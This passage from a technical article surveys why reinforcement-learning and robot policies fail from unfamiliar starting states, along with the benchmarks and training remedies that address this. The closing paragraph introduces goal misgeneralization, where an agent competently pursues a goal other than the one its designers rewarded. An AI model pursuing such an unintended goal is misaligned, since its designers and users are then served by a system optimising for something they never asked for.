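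Lan and colleagues watched the SAC agents run and found that each kept its balance with a different upper-body posture. An agent that takes over must move from the previous agent's posture to its own without falling, which it had little practice doing in training. A two-dimensional map of states from six Humanoid agents showed almost no overlap between agents, even those trained by the same method. Training agents to withstand disturbed observations did not solve the problem either. On Walker2d, those agents failed slightly more often than ordinary PPO agents, probably because another agent's posture is much further from the states an agent normally visits than a slightly altered observation is.

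The SAC agents' own value estimates gave some indication of where they would fail. On Humanoid, the estimate averaged 590 in the agent's own states. In states from other SAC agents, it averaged 305 where the agent went on to succeed and 103 where it failed. However, the estimates for successes and failures overlapped, and on Hopper the two averages were almost the same, at 355 and 337. The estimates were also too low for the successes, where the agents earned about as much reward as the other agents had. In Amidar, by contrast, the agent's estimates had been too high in unfamiliar states.

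These failures are avoidable. A method called Self-Trajectory Augmentation starts some training episodes from states the agent itself reached earlier. SAC agents trained this way failed from only 5.8% of the Humanoid states reached by other SAC agents.

### Falling compared with getting stuck

A longer time limit, a lucky random move or a memory of visited squares may free an agent stuck in a maze, but none of these can help after a fall that ends the episode. A longer limit can only increase failures for a walker that has to stay up for the whole test, whereas in a maze it can only turn failures into successes.

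The loss of points also has a different cause. In a maze with a step penalty, a stuck agent loses points at every step, whereas a fallen walker misses the rewards it would have earned by continuing to run. From the Humanoid states where SAC agents failed after taking over from other SAC agents, they averaged 319 points over the next 500 steps, while the other agents had collected 2,829.

Part of this contrast comes from the rules of the environment. If a fall doesn't end the episode, a walker that can't get up lies on the ground until time runs out, even though a better policy could stand up and keep walking. It is stuck in the same sense as the agent in the maze. Falls don't end the episode in HalfCheetah, and Lan and colleagues left it out because there was no standard way to decide when it had failed.

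### Robot arms that begin in a different pose

A robot arm bolted to a table can't fall over, so if it reaches for the wrong place, it can keep trying until the time limit. Its failures therefore often resemble those of agents in mazes.

Many current robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Most learn by copying human demonstrations, and some are then trained further by reinforcement learning. LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, provides 50 demonstrations per task and tests policies in layouts almost the same as those in the demonstrations. Many policies succeed more than 95% of the time under these conditions.

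Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a benchmark of 10,030 altered versions of these tasks. One of its seven categories changes only the arm's initial joint angles, by amounts from 0.1 to 0.5 (presumably radians, so up to about 29 degrees). This is a start shift in the strict sense. The table gives success rates in percent for five policies that Fei and colleagues tested and two from October 2026:

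| Policy | Standard tests | Changed starting pose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 3.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 6.0 |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5 | 31.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 31.9 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 46.2 |
| ABot-M0 (2026) | 96.8 | 60.8 |
| ΔWAM (2026) | 98.2 | 96.2 |

RIPT-VLA is the policy in this table known to have had reinforcement learning after imitation. From changed poses, it did no better or worse than OpenVLA-OFT, which learned by imitation. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also gives the two nearly equal scores over all seven categories, at 70.4% and 71.4%. Failure from an unfamiliar start is therefore not limited to reinforcement learning. A policy trained by imitation can also learn a narrow path if the demonstrations all begin in nearly the same way.

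More varied training data helped surprisingly little with changed arm poses in the 2025 experiments. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 trajectories from a wider range of scenes. Its success rate with changed arm poses rose from 21.7% to 30.3%, compared with a rise from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed camera positions.

One possible reason is that many policies express movements in coordinates fixed to the room. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) points out that the same intention can then require very different commands when the arm starts elsewhere. The paper's policy expresses movements in a local frame that depends on what the robot observes. It succeeded from 66.0% of the changed poses, the best result among the policies compared.

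The two newest results in the table differ on how much of the problem remains. *RoboSeed* (2026) tested ABot-M0 without extra training on the altered tasks and reports 942 successes in 1,550 attempts from changed poses. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a loss of only two points for its own policy after fine-tuning on the official demonstrations, and its best competitor reached 89.7%. The collapse seen in 2025 is no longer typical of the best policies, although a policy with a nearly perfect standard score can still fail from about four changed poses in ten. ΔWAM's result also shows that at least 96% of the benchmark's changed poses are solvable, so the earlier failures were mostly due to the policies rather than to impossible poses.

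### Moving the objects instead of the arm

Other robot tests keep the arm's starting position the same and move the objects it has to handle. These tests can reveal the same reliance on a familiar path, though they are not start shifts in the narrow sense.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) swapped the positions of objects in the LIBERO tasks. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, which usually succeed in the standard layouts, fell to zero. A newer policy, π0.5, did best on a set of tasks called LIBERO-Goal, where it succeeded 38% of the time. The policies often moved the gripper to the object's old location. When the researchers removed the object, a policy still closed its gripper on the empty spot.

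Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, measured how performance changes with distance. They generated 132,610 training trajectories with objects and furniture in new positions, and gave their policy an explicit list of detected objects and their coordinates. They then compared it with π0.5 on ten tasks, moving the target object along one axis of the table. Each success rate comes from 200 episodes:

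| Displacement | π0.5 | RageVLA | RageVLA, solvable episodes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| 7 cm | 91.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 14 cm | 59.5% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| 21 cm | 39.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| 28 cm | 10.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 44.5% | 83.0% |

At 35 cm, the object was beyond the arm's reach in half the episodes. Those episodes account for most of RageVLA's apparent collapse at that distance, whereas π0.5 also failed every solvable episode. RageVLA was weaker along the other axis, scoring 49.5% at 28 cm.

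To check that RageVLA was not replaying stored movements, Singh and Kanjilal gave each object another object's coordinates and left the camera images unchanged. Success in the original layouts fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy's movements depend on the coordinates. Both policies in this comparison learned by imitation, but they had different data and different inputs, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

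### Reinforcement learning from one demonstration, or copying fifty

In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (August 2026), Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues compare the two kinds of training more directly. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a single demonstration of each task, froze it, and used reinforcement learning to train a small second network that corrects its movements. On the three tasks they later used for position tests, this raised average success in the usual layouts from 13.3% to 85.8%. They compared the result with π0.5 fine-tuned on all 50 human demonstrations, which had similar success in those layouts.

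In the tests, the researchers moved the target objects by up to 5, 10 or 20 cm and turned them slightly. The numbers are success rates in percent, averaged over three training runs:

| Task | Training | Up to 5 cm | Up to 10 cm | Up to 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup and tomato sauce into basket | Reinforcement learning, 1 demonstration | 52.7 | 14.0 | 2.7 |
| Soup and tomato sauce into basket | Copying 50 | 94.7 | 68.7 | 25.3 |
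| Two coffee pots onto stove | Reinforcement learning, 1 demonstration | 49.3 | 22.7 | 2.7 |
| Two coffee pots onto stove | Copying 50 | 84.0 | 76.0 | 25.3 |
| Bowl into drawer | Reinforcement learning, 1 demonstration | 88.7 | 70.0 | 37.3 |
| Bowl into drawer | Copying 50 | 59.3 | 45.3 | 23.3 |
| Average | Copying 1 | 10.4 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Average | Reinforcement learning, 1 demonstration | 63.6 | 35.6 | 14.2 |
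| Average | Copying 50 | 79.3 | 63.3 | 24.7 |

On average, shifts of 5 and 10 cm reduced success much more for the reinforcement-trained policy than for the one that copied 50 demonstrations. The bowl task showed the opposite at every distance, so the pattern holds in only two of the three tasks. The two policies also differed in both training method and number of demonstrations. With one demonstration each, reinforcement learning did far better than copying at every distance.

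Reinforcement learning made the demonstrated behaviour much more reliable near the demonstration, but it did not make success any less sensitive to distance. At 20 cm, the reinforcement-trained policy's success rate was about 17% of its rate in the usual layouts. The same was true of the policy that had only copied one demonstration, though that figure is rough because the policy rarely succeeded anywhere.

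Kowshik and colleagues tested whether the small correcting network caused the poor performance when objects moved. They collected 50 successful runs from the reinforcement-trained policy and trained π0.5 to copy those instead of the human demonstrations. The new policy did even worse when objects moved. They attributed the difference to the data, because the human demonstrations covered a much wider region of the state space than the policy's successful runs.

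Results from further training support this explanation. When the reinforcement-trained policy continued learning with gradually larger displacements, its success rate with the coffee pots displaced by up to 10 cm rose from 22.7% to 75.3%, almost matching the rate achieved by copying 50 demonstrations. On the soup task, it rose only from 14.0% to 28.7%. All these displacement tests took place in simulation. The researchers also trained a real two-armed robot, whose success rate at putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate rose from 27% to 80%, but they did not report the same displacement tests on it.

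## Which changes to training help, and what do they cost?

Most remedies train the agent on a wider range of states. Either the simulator places the agent in new states at reset, or the agent reaches them by exploring. The methods differ mainly in which states they add, and many of their drawbacks result from that choice.

### Random starts in every episode

The simplest change is to draw each training start from a broad distribution. In the room with 20 untrained cells, about 83% of episodes would then begin in one of them. Kakade and Langford showed in 2002 that, under certain conditions, training from more uniform starts also improves the agent's performance from its original start. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) points out that they gave no practical way to construct such starts when the state space is unknown in advance.

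Training from random starting states usually slows learning and sometimes lowers the final score, as Reda and colleagues found with their simulated bodies. Robot tasks also need a way to produce valid starts, because random joint angles can put the arm inside the table.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, deal with both problems on a large scale. Their method, OmniReset, trains a simulated arm to move an object to a goal, such as screwing a leg into a table. It draws from four kinds of start:

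- the object lies on the table and the gripper is somewhere in the workspace
- the gripper is at or near a possible grasp point on the object
- the gripper already holds the object in the air
- the object is at or near its goal, for instance partly inserted, with the gripper touching it.

Before training, the program generates candidate states, runs the simulator for a few steps to let each one settle, and rejects any that are physically invalid. PPO then trains from the remaining states, drawn uniformly, with no demonstrations and no schedule from easy to hard. The arm learned its own ways of getting from one state to another. To insert a drawer, it flipped the drawer repeatedly and then pushed it into the cabinet, without grasping it.

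OmniReset needs a lot of computation. Yin and colleagues found that PPO learned faster and more stably with more simulations running in parallel. They suggest that large batches help early in training, when most attempts fail, by keeping the network from forgetting what it has learned.

Random starts can also vary less than they appear to. At each reset, *GOTT* (2026), a method for training robot hands, shifts the scene by up to 5 cm along each axis of the table and rotates it by any angle. It moves the hand and object together, so their relative positions vary only as much as the stored grasps it draws from.

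Saia (2025), in *Adaptive Restart Distributions for Accelerating Reinforcement Learning*, found that extra starts can help an agent learn, but badly chosen ones can do harm. In a simple task where a point had to get round a wall, an agent with a fixed start made no measurable progress in 600,000 steps. With one additional start, it learned gradually. With three, it learned sooner, but its success rate rose and fell. In a maze for a four-legged robot, adding two hand-picked starts made results worse than adding none. The robot stayed around those places and didn't learn to travel between them. Saia suspects this was partly because each reset put the robot in its default pose with zero velocity, a state it would rarely be in mid-run.

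### Why uniform starts can fail, and the reverse curriculum

Uniform starts work poorly when the only reward is for reaching the goal and most starts are too far away for an untrained agent to reach it. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained a simulated arm from uniformly drawn starts to put a ring on a peg and to turn a key in a lock. The arm succeeded from about 10% of starts in the ring task and 2% in the key task. The ring was already on the peg in 14% of the evaluation states for its task, and the key was somewhere in the keyhole in 22% for its task, so the agents had learned little beyond the final movements.

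In a maze, uniform training sometimes produced agents that could reach the goal from only one side. Each update used a batch of 50,000 steps, and early in training a batch might contain only a few successes, all from the same side of the goal. The update then made the agent more likely to move in the direction that had worked from that side, wherever it was in the maze.

The *reverse curriculum* avoids these problems by beginning next to the goal and working outward:

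1. Put one goal state on the list of starts.
2. Take states from the list and run up to 50 random actions from each, until there are 10,000 states. Keep 200 of them at random.
3. Add 100 useful starts from earlier rounds, so that the agent doesn't forget them.
4. Train the policy from these starts.
5. Keep the starts from which it succeeds between 10% and 90% of the time, and return to step 2.

The limits in step 5 remove starts that the agent has mastered and starts where it almost never gets a reward. The method uses random actions to generate new starts because they lead only to physically possible states, whereas a small random change to the joint angles might push the arm through an object.

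With the same learning algorithm, the reverse curriculum produced agents that completed both arm tasks from a wide range of distant starts. When Florensa and colleagues left out the filter in step 5, agents learned more slowly than with it but still did better than agents trained from uniform starts.

The method requires a simulator that can reset to any state, at least one known goal state, and a task in which random actions can lead from the goal to every relevant start and back. The last condition rules out tasks like the original Spanner problem, where the agent can't go back.

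OmniReset draws uniformly from its starts and needs no curriculum, which is consistent with these results because its starts and reward are different. Its pool deliberately includes many states near the goal or with the object already in hand, and it also rewards the arm for bringing the object closer. Florensa and colleagues drew from all feasible positions within 40 cm and rewarded only success.

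### Restarting from the agent's own past

An agent's own history is a convenient source of starting states because every state in it is reachable. *Position* (2024) uses a simple rule in its experiments, which restarts the agent in each visited state with a probability inversely proportional to the number of visits. A state visited 10 times is 100 times as likely to be chosen as one visited 1,000 times.

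Rarely visited states include many from which a walking robot is bound to fall. Self-Trajectory Augmentation (STA), which Lan and colleagues developed alongside relay evaluation, therefore looks for states that the agent once handled well but now rates poorly. Each training episode either begins from the ordinary start and runs for up to 1,000 steps, or begins from a stored state and runs for far fewer. A short run is enough because most failures come soon after a takeover.

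To decide which states to store, the method adds up the next 50 rewards:

$$\text{score}(s_t) = \sum_{i=t}^{t+49} r_i$$

The method stores a state if its score is among the highest in the latest round of training. The total for the whole episode would be a worse guide, since an exploratory action may cause a fall after a good beginning. For each restart, the method draws five stored states whose scores are still high by the agent's current standards and chooses the one with the lowest Q(s, π(s)), the agent's estimate of its return from that state.

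The researchers added STA to SAC and compared it with an approach that requires more training because it takes its restarts from 16 other pretrained agents. The numbers are failure rates in percent. All rows except the first come from relay evaluation.

| Body and source of the test starts | SAC | SAC with starts from 16 other agents | SAC with STA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, ordinary start | 0.62 | 2.65 | 0.45 |
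| Humanoid, SAC agents | 38.0 | 13.2 | 5.77 |
| Humanoid, hardened PPO agents | 83.8 | 58.1 | 25.2 |
| Walker2d, SAC agents | 26.9 | 5.38 | 7.33 |
| Hopper, SAC agents | 32.6 | 2.59 | 9.80 |

STA didn't reduce performance from the ordinary start. On Humanoid, agents trained with STA had an average return of 5,899 points from that start, compared with 5,650 for plain SAC. Each agent trained for three million steps with or without STA, whereas the approach that uses 16 other agents needs 17 training runs instead of one.

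Choosing the state with the lowest Q matters a great deal. When the method picked a stored state at random, the failure rate on Humanoid states from SAC agents was 19.7%. The choice made little difference on Hopper, where the agent's estimates hardly differ between familiar and unfamiliar states.

Adding starting states to training doesn't help if they all come from one other agent's path. In Humanoid, the failure rate rose from 38.0% to 55.7% with such restarts, perhaps because the trained agent specialised in the other agent's way of running.

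STA relies on frequent rewards, since a score over 50 steps is of little use in a maze that gives a reward only at the goal. Similar restarts also don't suit every task. When Saia restarted half of all episodes from earlier states, a simulated arm that had to move a cube to a new target each time learned more slowly and finished worse than without restarts. The stored states had been useful for targets that no longer applied. On HalfCheetah, where the agent can easily reach the best states from the ordinary start, early gains disappeared by the end of training.

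### Starts taken from demonstrations

If an expert can demonstrate the task, training episodes can start from states along the demonstrated route, which is known to work. Mehra and colleagues did this in the maze where a narrow passage runs between lava pits. They had 500 steps of demonstration from three runs, and their method, AuxSS, started each training episode in a state from a random subset of 150.

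AuxSS chooses dangerous states more often, and it detects danger from the length of the episode. If an episode from demonstration state i lasts L steps out of a possible H, that state gets the weight

$$W_i = \max\left(\frac{H-L}{H},\ \delta\right)$$

where δ is a small positive number that keeps every state in use. With H = 500, an episode that ends in lava after 50 steps gives a weight of 0.9, while one that lasts 400 steps gives 0.2. The method also adjusts the weights of nearby states. Episode length is a crude signal, because an agent that quickly reaches the goal may also have a short episode.

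Mehra and colleagues tested the agents from the maze's usual starts and from unfamiliar ones. SAC alone never reached the goal within 300,000 steps. AuxSS learned faster than two other methods that combine demonstrations with reinforcement learning, and did better from the unfamiliar starts, even when the other two had 15 times as much demonstration data. One of the two, JSRL, needs no special resets, because a guide policy controls the first part of each episode before the agent takes over. The handover point only moves back towards the usual start, so the agent can't return to practise something it has forgotten.

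Much of the difference came from how the starting states were weighted. Agents learned far more slowly when they drew starting states uniformly from the demonstrations or favoured states near the goal. A version with fixed weights, based on how dangerous each state is for an agent acting at random, learned faster at first, but its performance from the unfamiliar starts later declined. The best starting states apparently change as the agent improves. This evidence all comes from one maze, with 25 runs per method.

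### Sending training to the weak regions

The success maps described earlier show where an agent fails, and Gros and colleagues also used them to guide training. Müller (2022), in *DSMC Evaluation Stages with Restart*, describes the method. At regular intervals, training pauses while the program measures the agent's success rate E(J) from each region J of possible starts. If β(J) is the region's original share of starts, its new share is

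$$p(J) = \frac{(1 - E(J) + \epsilon_p)\,\beta(J)}{\sum_{J'} (1 - E(J') + \epsilon_p)\,\beta(J')}$$

The constant ε_p keeps a few starts in regions the agent has mastered. With ε_p = 0.1, the agent that had learned only the bottom row of the five-by-five room would begin 98% of its episodes in the 20 cells where it fails.

On a Racetrack map full of narrow paths and dead ends, a DQN agent trained from uniformly random cells reached the goal from 62% of starts on average. An agent trained with evaluation stages reached it from 72%. The improvement was clearest on the right side of the map, where the first agent was weakest. These are two example agents, so the comparison doesn't show how large the improvement usually is.

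Evaluation stages can only redistribute training among the starts that the task already has. On another map, where every episode began on the starting line, an agent trained this way reached the goal from that line only 80% of the time. It had trained mostly near the line and did badly further along. Müller's extension adds states the agent has visited to the possible starts. The repeated evaluations also take simulation time that could have gone into training.

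These methods make different choices about difficult starts:

| Method | Source of starts | Starts it favours | Main requirement or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random starts | All valid states | None | Slow learning if most starts are hopeless at first |
| Reverse curriculum | Random actions, beginning at the goal | Success rate of 10% to 90% | A known goal state and reversible moves |
| STA | The agent's own past | Once handled well, now rated low | Frequent rewards |
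| AuxSS | Demonstrations | Short episodes | Demonstrations, and failures that end the episode |
| Evaluation stages | The task's own starts | Lowest success rate | Repeated evaluation |

The reverse curriculum drops a start with a 0% success rate, while evaluation stages give it the highest priority. Prioritizing such a start is useful if the agent can learn to succeed from it. If no policy can, the start keeps its priority throughout training, so a designer should first remove unsolvable starts using the checks described earlier.

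### Exploring without special resets

All five methods need an environment that can begin an episode away from the usual start, and a real robot often can't be reset that way without help. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, changed only how the agent explores. They used the room from the example with 20 untrained cells, training from (0,0) and testing from (0,4), the top-left corner. The agent earned 2 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.04 for every other step, and episodes stopped after 250 steps.

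Both agents learned a table of values by Q-learning. One used ε-greedy exploration, the random-action rule described earlier. The other used *upper confidence bound* (UCB) exploration, which adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried and takes the action with the highest total:

$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}}$$

Here t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) counts the agent's earlier tries of action a from state s, and c sets the size of the bonus. The researchers tried ten values each of ε and c, and did 100 runs of 1,000 episodes for each value. At test time, both agents followed their greedy policies.

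Agents trained with UCB and with ε-greedy exploration both quickly became optimal from the training start. From the test start, the best possible return is 2 − 7 × 0.04 = 1.72 points, while an agent that gets stuck scores −10, a gap of 11.72. UCB closed the gap with almost no variation between runs. A large gap remained with ε-greedy exploration, and the runs varied widely, even at the best setting, ε = 0.9.

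At that setting, 90% of the agent's training actions were random, but random moves keep returning the agent to the same cells near the start. UCB's bonus instead pushes it towards whatever it has tried least. Jiang and colleagues cite a theoretical result that Q-learning needs more steps to learn accurate values everywhere when it visits the least-visited state-action pair less often.

With UCB, rewards have little influence on the agent's actions while it is learning. The best value of c was 45, so after 10,000 steps an action that the agent has tried 100 times has a bonus of about 13.7, while no reward in the room exceeds 2. Largely ignoring rewards does no harm in a simulated room but could be expensive or dangerous on a real robot.

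Changing the learning algorithm also helped. A policy-gradient agent with fairly simple exploration did much better than the ε-greedy agent, though not as well as the UCB agent. The researchers attribute this to how policy-gradient training uses the result of a whole episode to update every state the agent passed through. Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time, so a rarely visited cell needs many visits before its value reflects the goal.

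Counting visits isn't practical when states are camera images. The researchers' version for neural networks, EDE, trains several value estimates at once and explores where they disagree. With five estimates, it ran about 2.4 times slower than the method it builds on. On unseen levels of video games, EDE scored 22.1 in BigFish, where PPO scored 3.7, but only 3.4 in Maze, where PPO scored 5.5.

Poly-PPO, the method with which Hamid and colleagues had their best results from moved starts, scores a set of n attempts by

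$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau_i)\; d(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_n)$$

where R(τ_i) is the return of attempt i and d measures how varied the attempts are, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Four successes with d = 0.25 score the same as two successes and two failures with d = 0.5. Every attempt in a set receives the same update, so training can reinforce a failed attempt that went somewhere new. The version they tested made eight attempts from each of its mid-episode restarts, but the method can also work from a single fixed start.

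### Once starts are random, the test needs held-out starts

If an agent trains from all 24 cells of the room, every start in a random-start test is one it has trained from. The score still measures how well the agent does from those starts, but not how well it would do from starts it hasn't trained from. To measure that, the tester has to keep some starts out of training.

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) draws two separate sets of initial states from one distribution. The agent trains only on the first set and is tested on the second without further learning. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) comes closer to changing the start alone. Its agent trained from 40 starts, and the 40 test starts used the same layouts, with only the agent's position and direction changed. Agents with more varied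 experience in their replay buffers did better from the new starts, while their training performance hardly changed. The same trend appeared in a second test with new layouts.

An agent may already know a held-out starting state from passing through it during training. If the tester holds out only the middle cell of the room, the agent may walk through it whenever it starts above or to the left. Holding out the left column and top row is a harder test, because no shortest path from the other 15 cells enters those nine, so the agent has experience there only if it explores.

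An agent that has learned the right action in every reachable state will pass either test. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) states that a policy optimal in every state reachable during training is also optimal from any test start among those states. *Explore-Go* (2024) recommends training on as many reachable states as possible even when the test starts are unreachable, because an agent that has trained on more states that require the same action is more likely to ignore irrelevant differences between them.

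Methods that choose their own starts can let held-out ones back into training. STA could store a held-out state as the agent passes through it, so the designer has to block such states from STA's memory. Evaluation stages use success rates to decide where to train next, so the final test needs starts that were not used to calculate those rates or to choose settings. Jiang and colleagues picked the values of ε and c that gave the highest return from the test start, so their comparison shows each method at its best on a start already used to tune it.

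## What does a pass or a failure prove?

A random-start test shows whether an agent reached the goal, but not why. An agent that fails may have learned only one path, or it may have started in a state from which no policy could succeed. An agent that passes may have learned a general way of finding the goal, or it may have only memorized the right move for every square of one room.

### Other explanations for a failure

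Before blaming a memorised path, a tester has to rule out four other causes:

| Possible cause | Control | Result that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| No policy can reach the goal from this start | Search for a route, or try a reference agent | Some policy succeeds from the same start |
| The time limit is too short | Repeat the test with a much longer limit | The agent still fails |
| Different states look the same to the agent | Train another agent from random starts, with the same observations and memory | The other agent succeeds |
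| Training stopped too early | Keep training from the fixed start and repeat the test at intervals | The score from the new starts doesn't rise |

Look-alike states are easy to miss because an agent can still perform perfectly from its training start. Suppose the goal is the centre of the five-by-five room, and the agent observes only whether there is a wall on each of its four sides. It starts in the middle of the left-hand column, learns to move right, and reaches the goal in two moves. The eight squares around the goal all look the same, so a deterministic policy without memory must take the same action in all of them. If that action is "right", the agent can enter the centre only from the left. It succeeds from two of the 24 possible starting squares, and no other policy of this kind does better. An agent with memory could walk to a corner and count its steps from there to the centre.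 The failure comes from what the agent can observe and remember, so neither longer training nor more starting states would fix it.

To narrow down why an agent fails from random starts, the tester can train a second agent from random starts, with the same network, observations, memory and number of training steps. If the second agent reaches the goal where the first failed, those starts are solvable, the time limit is long enough and the observations contain enough information. The first agent's narrow training is then the likely cause, especially if the result holds for several pairs of agents with different random seeds. If the second agent also fails, the cause remains unknown.

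An undertrained agent should do better from new starting states as it trains longer from the original one. In the experiments on policy confounding, PPO eventually did worse from the new states, so more training of the same kind would not have helped.

### How a table can pass

Suppose an agent stores one action for each square of the room, with the goal in the bottom-right corner. It trains from all 24 other squares until it has stored "right" for the bottom row (row 0) and "down" everywhere else. It then takes a shortest route from every start, so it passes the most thorough start test the room allows.

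Now the tester puts a block on (2,0), the middle square of the bottom row. Every remaining square still has a route to the goal, but the agent's table hasn't changed. The agent succeeds from nine of the 23 starts (39%) and ends up pushing against the block from the other 14. It had learned the right move for each square of the original layout, but not how to find a route through a different one.

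*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* makes the same point about tables. A policy that completely overfits to the reachable states can score perfectly from all of them, so "generalisation" may be the wrong word for its success. The paper puts Jiang and colleagues' grid experiment in this category. Their UCB agent could walk to the test corner during training, so thorough exploration was enough to pass the test.

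For an agent that will only work in one room, such coverage may be enough. A pass is misleading when someone takes it as evidence of how the agent would do in another room.

### Testing on the same layouts and on new ones

In *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, a group at Delft University of Technology built two test sets to separate coverage from a more general skill. Their DQN agents moved through a grid of four small rooms joined by doorways. The agents could turn left, turn right or move forward, and their reward was 1 at the goal and 0 otherwise. Each agent trained from 40 starting states, which differed in the agent's position and direction, the goal and the doorways.

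- **The reachable set** took each training start and changed only the agent's position and direction. The agent could have walked to any of these 40 test states during training.
- **The unreachable set** took those 40 test states and changed the doorways to an arrangement that never occurred in training. No action moves a doorway, so the agent could not have visited any of these states.

Only the first of these tests is strictly a start shift. An agent that does well on the reachable set and badly on the unreachable one has probably learned the training layouts square by square. If it does well on both, it has learned something that carries over to new layouts, at least those of the same kind.

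The researchers varied how long the agents explored. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to 1% over 50,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the setting, and the replay buffer kept all past experience. They trained 100 agents with different seeds for each setting. With longer exploration, the final policy was optimal in a larger fraction of the reachable states, and the agents did better on both test sets.

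Coverage can directly explain the improvement on the reachable set, but it can help on the unreachable set only through what the network learned from the states the agent visited. To locate that knowledge, the researchers froze the early layers of trained networks, replaced the later ones, and briefly trained the replacements on the narrow routes that a good policy follows from the training starts. The new networks quickly regained the old performance on both test sets, and those whose frozen layers came from agents with more varied experience did better. The early layers, which a tabular agent lacks, had apparently learned a representation of the grid that also worked with unfamiliar doorways.

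In a longer run of a million steps, test performance began to fall after exploration ended, because varied experiences made up a shrinking share of the buffer. Performance kept rising when the agent sampled each distinct state–action pair in the buffer with equal probability.

### Does wider coverage produce a general rule?

The group later looked for training methods that improve performance on unreachable starts. *Explore-Go* begins each training episode with a random number of steps under a separate policy that explores and ignores the task's reward. The agent then takes over from the state that policy reached and trains only on what follows. This varies the training starts without requiring a simulator that can place the agent in arbitrary states.

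One demonstration uses a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the middle. Each of the four training tasks starts the agent at the end of a different arm and has its own background colour. Along the best routes, the agent can tell which way to move from the colour alone. An agent trained with ordinary PPO learned all four tasks but did not reliably reach the goal against a white background. An agent trained with Explore-Go did much better on white, because it saw each colour in every arm during training and so colour no longer predicted the right action. These results are averages over 100 seeds.

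In this example, the same shortcut could cause both kinds of failure. An agent that goes by colour would probably also fail a plain start test, such as beginning in another arm against a familiar background. A wider range of starts removed the shortcut.

Random starting states don't guarantee success in new layouts. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained PPO with Explore-Go on 200 versions of the four-room task. The agents averaged 0.92 on the training versions and 0.74 on 200 unseen ones. The researchers then trained ten fresh networks to copy each agent's action probabilities over a varied set of states. Averaging the ten networks' outputs gave a score of 0.84 on the unseen versions, while a single copy scored 0.72. The copies learned from the original 200 versions, so a good part of the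 gap between training and unseen scores came from how the network generalised, not from a lack of training layouts.

A count of visited states can't replace a test either. In the 2026 version of *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, a DQN agent that explored throughout training tried more of the reachable state–action pairs than an agent with Explore-Go, but it did worse on unseen layouts and its value estimates were less accurate. The researchers suggest that exploratory steps often lead to states whose value the agent has not yet learned, so it trains on wrong targets. Their experiments don't fully isolate this cause.

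### Does an agent owe anything away from its training start?

Arguably, none of this matters for an agent that always begins in the same place, because it earns the best possible return if it is optimal in every state it will visit. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* accepts this argument for an agent that works only on its training task, and calls learning to be optimal anywhere else "a wasted effort". That learning could also use up network capacity that the agent needs for the states it does visit.

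The usual reply is that agents don't stay on their paths. Suppose an agent always succeeds when nothing disturbs it. Let p be the probability that something pushes it off its path during an episode, and q its success rate after that. Its overall success rate is

$$1 - p\,(1-q)$$

If each step has a 0.1% chance of displacing the agent, the probability p of at least one displacement in a 200-step episode is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. An agent that never recovers succeeds 82% of the time, and one that recovers nine times out of ten succeeds 98% of the time. Over the four moves of the bottom-row agent, p is 0.4%, so the two success rates would be nearly equal.

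Displacement can come from at least three sources:

- **Noise.** A wheel slips, or somebody bumps into the robot.
- **Handovers.** A person or another program controls the first part of the task, as in relay evaluation, where simulated runners often fell after taking over in mid-stride.
- **The agent's own errors.** A blurred camera image leads to one wrong move, which takes the agent to a less familiar state, where it is more likely to make another.

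These replies are weaker if the same disturbances were common in training, because the agent has already practised recovering from them. Also, q is the success rate from the places where disturbances leave the agent, which may all lie close to its path. A uniform random-start test counts a distant corner that the agent will never enter as much as any of these places. To predict performance in use, the tester should draw starts from logged disturbances and handovers.

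The objection holds when p is zero or close to it. If the reset, the environment, the observations and the policy are all deterministic, and nobody intervenes, every episode repeats the first one exactly. One successful run then shows that every later run will succeed, and the agent's behaviour elsewhere has no practical effect. An agent that finds a single route through a fixed puzzle is one example. Its failure from other squares still shows that it hasn't learned to solve the puzzle in general, but its user may not have needed that.

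How much wider training reduces training performance depends on the method. In the DQN experiments with 40 starts, longer exploration barely reduced training return. In the 2026 experiments, PPO with Explore-Go did worse than ordinary PPO on its training layouts but better on new ones.

### Lost ability or the wrong goal?

An agent can also miss the goal because it is competently pursuing a different one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of failure in unfamiliar conditions. In a *capability generalization failure*, the agent no longer does anything sensible, while in *goal misgeneralization* it still acts competently but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

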